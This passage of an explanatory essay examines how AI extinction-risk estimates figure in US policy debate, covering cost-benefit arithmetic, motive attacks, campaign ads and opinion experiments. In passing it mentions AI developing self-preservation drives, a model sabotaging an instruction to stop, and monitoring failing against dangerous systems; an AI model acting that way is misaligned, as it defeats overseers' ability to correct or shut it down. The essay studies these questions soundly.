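*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar divide among 111 AI experts. One group saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, but the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so neither group was clearly better informed. Only one in ten of the people contacted replied, so the results may not represent AI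 experts as a whole.

When engineers disagree about a measurement, averaging their answers often helps because their errors partly cancel. Averaging helps less when two groups have different theories. Suppose a legislator trusts Hinton's 10 percent and Ng's one in ten million equally. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, another standard way to combine such numbers, is the square root of their product, or 0.01 percent. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of 500, and neither expert can say which average is right.

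People can disagree about the odds of catastrophe and still agree about what to do. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were generally overstated, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Legislators therefore need to know whether the disputed part of an estimate affects their decision.

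### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Cost-benefit analysis offers a way to find out. Assume a country of 340 million people whose government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. If a law reduces the probability of everyone's death by Δ*p*, its expected benefit is

Δ*p* × 340,000,000 × $10,000,000.

A law that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 340 lives on average, the same as a safety rule certain to save 340 people. This benefit comes to $3.4 billion. The calculation leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born, so many people who worry about extinction would consider the figure far too low.

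Supporters of regulation can use this result without settling the argument over risk figures. A testing and reporting law that costs the country $100 million breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 3 in 100 million. The table shows what share of the total risk a law would have to remove to break even at three assumed costs. It treats all four estimates as the chance that AI kills the whole population, although they cover different periods.

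| Estimate of the risk | Testing and reporting law, $100 million | Pause, $1 trillion | Long ban, $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Ng) | 29% | Can't break even | Can't break even |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 0.0008% | 8% | Can't break even |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | 0.0001% | 1% | 49% |
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | 0.00003% | 0.3% | 15% |

The cheap law looks worthwhile in almost every row of the table. Even Ng could support it if he thought it would remove a third of the risk. Bourgon, Krueger and Dwyer said it hardly matters whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, and the arithmetic supports this for cheap laws.

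Critics see this as the method's flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. When the possible loss is large enough, the method can justify almost any proposal. One law might slow American AI companies down, while another might subsidize them so that they stay ahead of less careful foreign rivals. Supporters of each could claim that it lowers the risk by one in a million, and the formula would value each at $3.4 billion, although the two laws work against each other. If the subsidy actually *raises* the risk by one in a million, it does $3.4 billion of harm. Nobody can detect a change that small, so nobody can check whether either law raises or lowers the risk.

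A defender of the calculation could compare laws by how much risk each removes per dollar, so that a government with a limited budget could choose the more effective ones instead of approving everything. The population and the value of a life would not affect the comparison, because they are the same for every law. But the government would need to know how much each law reduces the risk, and no published risk figure measures that.

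### The level of the risk and the effect of a law

A cost-benefit case needs the difference between two probabilities:

Δ*p* = P(catastrophe without the law) − P(catastrophe with the law).

A typical p(doom) averages the risk if governments act and the risk if they don't, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks action is. A senator who hears only the final figure can't tell how much the speaker thinks a law would reduce the risk. For example, two experts might both say 15 percent. One believes that a proposed law would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 and has an even chance of passing. The other thinks the risk is 15 percent with or without the law. On the assumptions above, the law is worth $340 trillion to the first expert and nothing to the second.

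Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with an asteroid. Suppose astronomers find one heading for Earth, and everyone is confident that a space agency will deflect it. The probability of extinction is then close to zero, but only because of the mission, so it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the probability is low. An optimist's low p(doom) may likewise assume that governments will pass the law under debate.

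A high estimate of the risk of catastrophe can weaken the case for a modest law. Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99 percent, thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, requiring companies to test their models before release would barely reduce the risk, and he would have little reason to support the requirement unless it helped stop the technology altogether. Someone who puts the risk at 3 percent and thinks that good testing would prevent most of it has a much stronger reason to support the requirement.

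Some experts do say what their estimates assume. Tegmark's answer to Sanders was for a world with completely unregulated AI, and Krueger's was for one in which "we don't do anything". These come closer to the first term in the formula, but neither man gave a number for the second. Christiano made a different conditional prediction in September 2026, after joining OpenAI's board. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. A law could try to improve alignment, but a legislator would still have to ask how much a particular bill would do so.

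The reader with the asteroid example went further and concluded that probabilities were useless for AI policy because no one can define a world without safety efforts. Companies want their products to do what customers ask, so they work on control even when no law requires it. But a legislature can instead compare what companies would do under existing law with what they would do under the bill. This still involves guessing, but about something narrower, and years of experience with testing and reporting rules in other industries may help.

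### Laws for people who disagree about the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. According to oliviahelens's critical summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology makes reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and favors resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also warned in the essay that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

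Several measures that legislators have proposed meet that standard. A duty to report serious incidents helps authorities respond to a cyberattack, whether or not the model used in it could threaten humanity. Tests can show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Whistleblower protections let employees reveal that their company has broken its own safety rules, and they place little burden on companies that follow their rules. All three measures also give legislators evidence that could narrow the disagreement about larger dangers.

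People with opposed views of the long-term risk support measures like these. Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, reports that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible but backed outside auditors and said that laboratories shouldn't ship models they can't control. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found that the skeptics' policy priorities agree substantially with those of "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

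A law can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still be inadequate. One of their readers said that a policy should also do good on balance if the risk is *high*. A rule that makes companies publish test results but lets them release a model that failed would be useful if the danger is small, but perhaps nearly useless if it is large. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it from outside, without alignment. If it is right, measures such as monitoring and audits may fail against the most dangerous systems. A legislature that passes only the least burdensome measures is still betting that the higher estimates are wrong.

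Only a much higher estimate would justify a ban or a long pause, as the last column of the table shows. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median would reject a $50 trillion ban even if it worked perfectly. Someone who accepts 10 percent should support it if it removed a sixth of the risk, but would also have to believe that other countries would join or that the ban would work without them. The losses from a ban are as uncertain as the risk, and they include any medical advances it would delay, as ITIF said of the bill from Sanders and Casar. If the losses were smaller, a lower estimate would justify the ban.

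Legislators can also write a law that becomes stricter when specified events happen. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the government order a shutdown after a model sabotaged an instruction to stop. Legislators would then debate which events should count as a warning instead of debating the odds of extinction, but such a law works only if a warning comes early enough. AI Futures Project rejects the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits. If progress can suddenly become very fast, there may be little time between the first clear warning and the catastrophe.

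## Attacks on the motives and priorities of those who cite the figures

Politicians and investors who oppose AI regulation often attack the people who cite risk figures instead of arguing, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody can support the figures with evidence. They say that these people want to sell something, that a wealthy network pays them, that they have seen too many films, or that their caution would let China win. Some critics who want regulation also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing.

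Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, combined most of these charges in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted alcohol banned for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers include company heads who would gain from rules that shut out new competitors. He compared the sincere believers to an apocalyptic cult and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

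Even where such charges are fair, most of them say nothing about whether 10 percent is too high.

### Selling a product or shaping the rules

In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Two years later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also made a charge of self-interest, writing that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a wave of state regulation. Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, a few weeks earlier.

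Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A law that burdens Anthropic and spares startups is poorly suited to keeping startups out. The charge was even weaker for SB 1047, because OpenAI opposed that bill, as did trade groups whose members include Google and Amazon. But the exemption doesn't settle whether Anthropic could gain an advantage over competitors of its own size, because a company might benefit from a rule that costs it money if its rivals find compliance harder.

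After the warnings of September 2026, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Donald Trump asked the same day when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance suspected that the companies would benefit from the rules, but if the rules would ruin them, as Trump thought, it is hard to attribute their support for regulation to greed.

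Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave critics a new motive to point to. The company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that risks took up 80 of the 261 pages, while the description of the business took up only 48. This is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it would also be a strange way to advertise. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* reports that the shares rose by more than 34 percent on the first day of trading before falling back. The warnings clearly didn't scare buyers away, but the rise doesn't show that they attracted any.

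Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's share sale came from people who think the danger from AI is real. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, signed what became known as the "misanthropic statement", which accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark says that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction, while boasting to investors that their work on it is a "competitive advantage". If he is right, Anthropic is behaving recklessly, but its warnings may still be true.

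A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. In terms of odds,

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it isn't).

Suppose a senator puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent. If Anthropic would be twice as likely to issue its warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the senator should move to about 4 percent. If it would issue the same warning either way because fear is good for business, the senator should stay at 2 percent. Proving that a company has a selfish motive can therefore justify disregarding its warning, but it gives no reason to think the risk is lower than it seemed before the warning.

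Some witnesses don't fit the charge of self-interest. Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving early, and Hinton left Google before giving his best-known warnings. The people offering reassurance have interests too. Jensen Huang dismissed the laboratories' fears while running Nvidia, which sells chips to them. The New Republic reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. A senator who discounts what Amodei says because of his interests should do the same with Huang and Trump.

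### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Critics also charge that rich donors have manufactured the fear of extinction. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was financing AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network was focusing Washington on remote dangers and steering it toward rules that might favor leading AI companies.

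Opponents of SB 1047 made the same kind of attack the following year. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, had received money from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools and might have found customers among the developers the bill covered. Hendrycks responded by announcing that he would give up his stake. That removed his financial interest, but the wider charge about donors was harder to rebut because the grants were real.

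Sacks calls the alleged network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says it includes former Biden administration officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that when the warnings spread in September 2026, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI. The warnings came eight weeks before the election, but they also came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, which explains the timing without a conspiracy.

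Donors can influence which experts a senator meets without influencing what those experts believe. The funding therefore gives Congress good reason to ask who pays its advisers and to hear from others, but little reason to conclude that the advisers are wrong. Money also comes from more than one side. Two months after its first report, Politico found that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a different nonprofit.

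### Harms that AI is already doing

The diversion argument comes mostly from people who are critical of AI companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, and the linguist Emily Bender had warned about the harms of language models before ChatGPT existed. With two co-authors, they responded to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter by criticizing what they called a dangerous ideology that focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual harms. The harms they named were worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

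These critics wanted more regulation. That spring, Gebru and researchers from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, were among the signatories of a brief urging the European Union to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act. But Zoe Lofgren used a version of the critics' argument to oppose California's SB 1047. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 Huang called the laboratories' fears a "distraction", but added that if they couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

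The strength of the diversion argument depends on whether attention to extinction risk reduces attention to problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring programs. The argument does not refute any estimate of the probability of extinction. Wiener could answer Lofgren with a list of nine other AI bills because California's Legislature had time for all of them. Congress is slower, and a committee that holds its only AI hearing of the year on extinction will have less time to consider discrimination. Experiments can test whether voters make the same trade-off.

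Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, rejects the choice between addressing present harms and addressing future ones. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Greer expresses distrust of the "self-interested billionaires" but takes seriously their claim that AI is dangerous. Greer wants strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm.

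Trump's response in September suggests another way that talk of extinction might hurt campaigns about present harms. He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers", treating people who fear extinction and people who object to noisy data centers near their homes as a single movement. If voters come to see them that way too, ridicule of the fear of extinction may damage the complaint about data centers. However, that complaint did very well in November.

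### Films and failed prophecies

On September 14, 2026, Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all!" RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) counts six posts on the subject that day. In another post, he said the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had said climate change would end the world, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He also phoned Huang that day during an interview on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

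Four days before Trump's posts, The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported similar remarks from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He described the warnings as little more than fear of data centers and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets, and cautioned against a recurring "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment or the end of humanity. He thought competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk. Michael said the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

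A serious version of this charge does bear on the probability. If a group keeps predicting disasters that don't happen, listeners should trust its next prediction less. Omaar makes a milder form of this argument in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, noting that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it can't control. However, the argument applies only if the earlier scares resemble the current one. Climate scientists didn't produce Hinton's or Hubinger's estimates, and the methods have little in common. Gladstone AI's expired estimates for 2024 would be a better example, though at 4 to 20 percent they hardly count as a failed prediction.

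House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to explain what the president had meant. "We've all seen this movie before," he told reporters, describing a cycle in which the media and social media get "spun up" and everybody says "we're all … going to be dead in 10 years". He said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead by then. Johnson turned Hubinger's estimate into a flat prediction, which is much easier to dismiss. Hubinger had given a probability of over 10 percent, which allows for a large chance that people survive the decade.

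### The race with China

On September 10, two days after the Anthropic researchers' warnings, Ted Cruz made the China argument bluntly in an interview with Politico: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026) quotes the remark with dismay in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. According to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, Cruz said that China was setting no safety limits and that most technology leaders put the United States about six months ahead. He argued that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months and then take a large lead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves.

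Cruz claims here that a law could make things worse, and he doesn't deny the danger. His claim bears on what legislators most need to know, which is how much a law would change the risk. If Chinese developers are more careless, an American ban could raise the probability of catastrophe even if every published figure is correct.

But the argument works only against laws that would use up the American lead over China. On Cruz's estimate, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would use up all of it unless China paused too. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would use about a quarter, even if every American company did the same, and a duty to report incidents would use almost none. The administration has nevertheless made a similar argument against a much wider range of laws. KION reports that, while Congress was considering a national framework for AI, the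 administration claimed that state regulations threaten to hold back an industry that is a national security priority.

The argument also depends on whoever is ahead being able to control what they build. A lead helps against a hostile government with better weapons, but building superintelligence six months early offers little protection if nobody knows how to control it. Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry and called for cooperation with China on safety. There is some sign of concern in Beijing. The day before Trump's posts, the Chinese minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning that AI endangered the country's national security. But RTL Today reports that he was worried about foreign powers using AI against China and called the technology the "main battleground" of global competition, which Cruz could quote in support of his own view.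 Chinese state media dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What the industry's political ads talk about

Andreessen's side of the debate also funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that began in August 2025 with $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, and it would follow Sacks's position on regulation. AI safety advocates responded with a rival network, Public First. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

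Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about whatever mattered to voters, even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told reporters that the country must not surrender its technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers", but the ads were about other things. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. She opens with an ad praising a Utah Democrat for resisting Trump's movement and another praising a Texas Republican for belonging to it. The Texas Tribune (2026) confirms that the Texas ad doesn't mention AI. More examples appear in Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and in Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

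| Candidate | Who paid | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Think Big, part of Leading the Future | He "fought back against MAGA" |
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | American Mission, part of Leading the Future | He is a "MAGA warrior" |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Leading the Future's network, in opposition | His former employer, Palantir, works for immigration enforcement |
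| Celeste Maloy, Republican, Utah | One of the two AI networks | Trump says she "will never let you down" |
| Val Hoyle, Democrat, Oregon | One of the two AI networks | She stands up to drug companies and fights for local jobs |

None of the quoted lines mentions extinction, loss of control or a risk figure. Five ads are a small sample, and others may have raised the subject. Still, the ad against Bores is informative because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI. If Leading the Future had thought that calling him a doomer would lose him votes, this race was the obvious place to do it. Instead, the ad attacked him from the left over his time at a company that helps to deport immigrants.

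The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost. They then mostly withdrew, and Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put total contributions by Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

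Supporters of regulation can't credit the result to the risk figures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the industry's trouble largely to anger about data centers. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision. The question combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many voters had extinction in mind. Miller and colleagues note that national politics also favored Democrats that year.

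### Opponents who moved in 2026

Some opponents of regulation softened their positions after the September warnings. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future that month. His reasons could include the warnings, the network's poor prospects or OpenAI's own interests. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who was already fighting data centers, thought the doomers had a point and called opposition to restrictions on AI a "losing position".

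Cruz's shift matters most because he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and had supported a federal ban on state AI regulation. But he told CNN that the warnings were "scary as hell" and that the country needed "substantially more regulation". The Korea Daily reports that he was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He made his remark about killer robots in the same week, so he had not given up the China argument. The American Conservative suggests that he may be looking for a way to challenge Vance for the presidency in 2028, which shows that people who start to worry about AI also have their motives questioned.

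On *The View*, Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" and said he had read all of Coxon's posts and found them extremely worrying. He also recalled his shock when Musk put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Guardian*. In the months after Musk gave him that estimate in March 2025, Cruz had led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI.

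## Experiments and polls on the public

Zoe Lofgren and other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They found that headlines about catastrophe made readers think AI somewhat more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms.

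### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks, with short introductions. The second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, the third read about the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the texts differed in content but not much in style.

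People who read about existential risks rated AI's capability to cause an existential disaster 0.28 points higher in February and 0.25 points higher in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. These effects are probably real but modest, at 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range.

The evidence on distraction comes from how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI is of causing these harms, how likely they are within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

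| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the February increase of 0.18 passes, and it contradicts the distraction theory, because reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of doing immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction, the May drop in perceived impact, narrowly misses the threshold and didn't recur in June with a larger American sample.

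People using a rating scale can call every risk serious, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that allocate money, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up, so the effects may have faded within days.

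The article's results don't show what a risk figure adds to a warning, because it never compares a headline that contains a percentage with the same headline without one. It describes the headlines by theme and gives their wording only in an appendix.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. They support this with a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025.

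The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Every respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the danger at the center of SB 1047, scored in the middle. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. The theme ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

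These scores measure which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. One theme would have come first even if none of the 18 messages would have led anyone to sign a petition. The experiment had no control group that saw no message, and nobody counted signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to call a senator.

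Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about extinction. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk might have done better with other wording. Its low rank across age groups doesn't rule this out, because everyone chose among the same 18 messages.

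To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches to argue that earlier warnings didn't create demand for regulation. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. The timing gives their argument some support, but they call search data limited and volatile, and people can support a law without searching for it.

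Even if they are right about extinction, the result may not apply to risk figures, because a message can warn of extinction without giving the odds. The test compared themes and styles of persuasion, such as storytelling and appeals to consensus, so it can't show whether adding "10 percent" would have made the extinction messages more or less effective.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation may change people's views more than a single line does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his arguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's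 estimates changed.

About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterward, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 people. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

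The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which looks like a bigger change only because it moved from one range to the next. Most people didn't change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
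| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds the most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The experts' drop comes from just two people. People also rated their familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before.

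Kestin and Soares calculate that the result is 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as it would be if changes up and down were equally common:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 / (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734.

This makes chance a poor explanation for the changes, but it doesn't show what caused them. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered a second time without hearing the talk. Some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk. A better design would have a random half of the audience answer the second survey just before he began.

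The average change may also be too high because 40 people who answered the first survey could not be matched to the second. People who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave early or skip the second survey. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average change would fall from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

The audience was also very unlike the public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Afterward, 96 percent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73 to 85 percent. The audience's starting estimate of 50.5 percent can't be compared directly with the AI researchers' median of 5 percent, because only the audience was told to assume that companies would face little interference.

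Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate a probability, but did not test how people respond to hearing one. Their study is more relevant to whether campaigners should explain their reasons. It suggests that an hour of explanation can raise the estimates of interested newcomers, but most voters will see only a headline.

### Testing the number itself

None of these studies gives some people a warning with a percentage and others the same warning without one. Isaac King expects an unfamiliar kind of number to put listeners off, while Axios expects outsiders to hear 10 percent as a safety alarm. Testing who is right would require an experiment with at least four groups.

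One group would read a short warning, attributed to an AI researcher, that AI could kill everyone within the next decade. A second and third group would read the same warning with an added sentence putting the chance at 1 percent for one group and 10 percent for the other. A fourth would read a text of similar length on another subject. Comparing the first group with the fourth would show the effect of the warning, and comparing it with the second and third would show the effect of the number. All three warnings would have to describe the same outcome and time span.

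Researchers would then ask how much people trusted the speaker, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether they supported a particular bill whose costs were stated. They could also invite everyone to sign a real petition, and repeat the questions a few weeks later.

A warning that cites a 10 percent risk could easily backfire. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies public opinion and policy, asked American adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, but the most common was about 1 percent. Many people might therefore find 10 percent reassuring, and many others might find it alarming. These reactions could cancel out in an average, so researchers would do well to collect people's own estimates some days before showing them the warning.

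The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose about half of people support a bill, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*².

Detecting a 5-point difference requires about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 4,400 in each group, or 17,600 people in four groups. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their June sample evenly, they had about 1,200 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points on a yes-or-no question like this one. A smaller experiment that found no effect would not show that the figure was harmless or useless.

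Also testing whether the speaker's job matters would take even more people. Gold thought Hubinger's figure was persuasive because Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic. To test that, researchers could show people a warning from either an Anthropic scientist or an outsider, with or without the 10 percent figure. To detect whether the figure adds 3 points more support when it comes from the Anthropic scientist than from the outsider, they would need about 8,700 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 35,000 in all.

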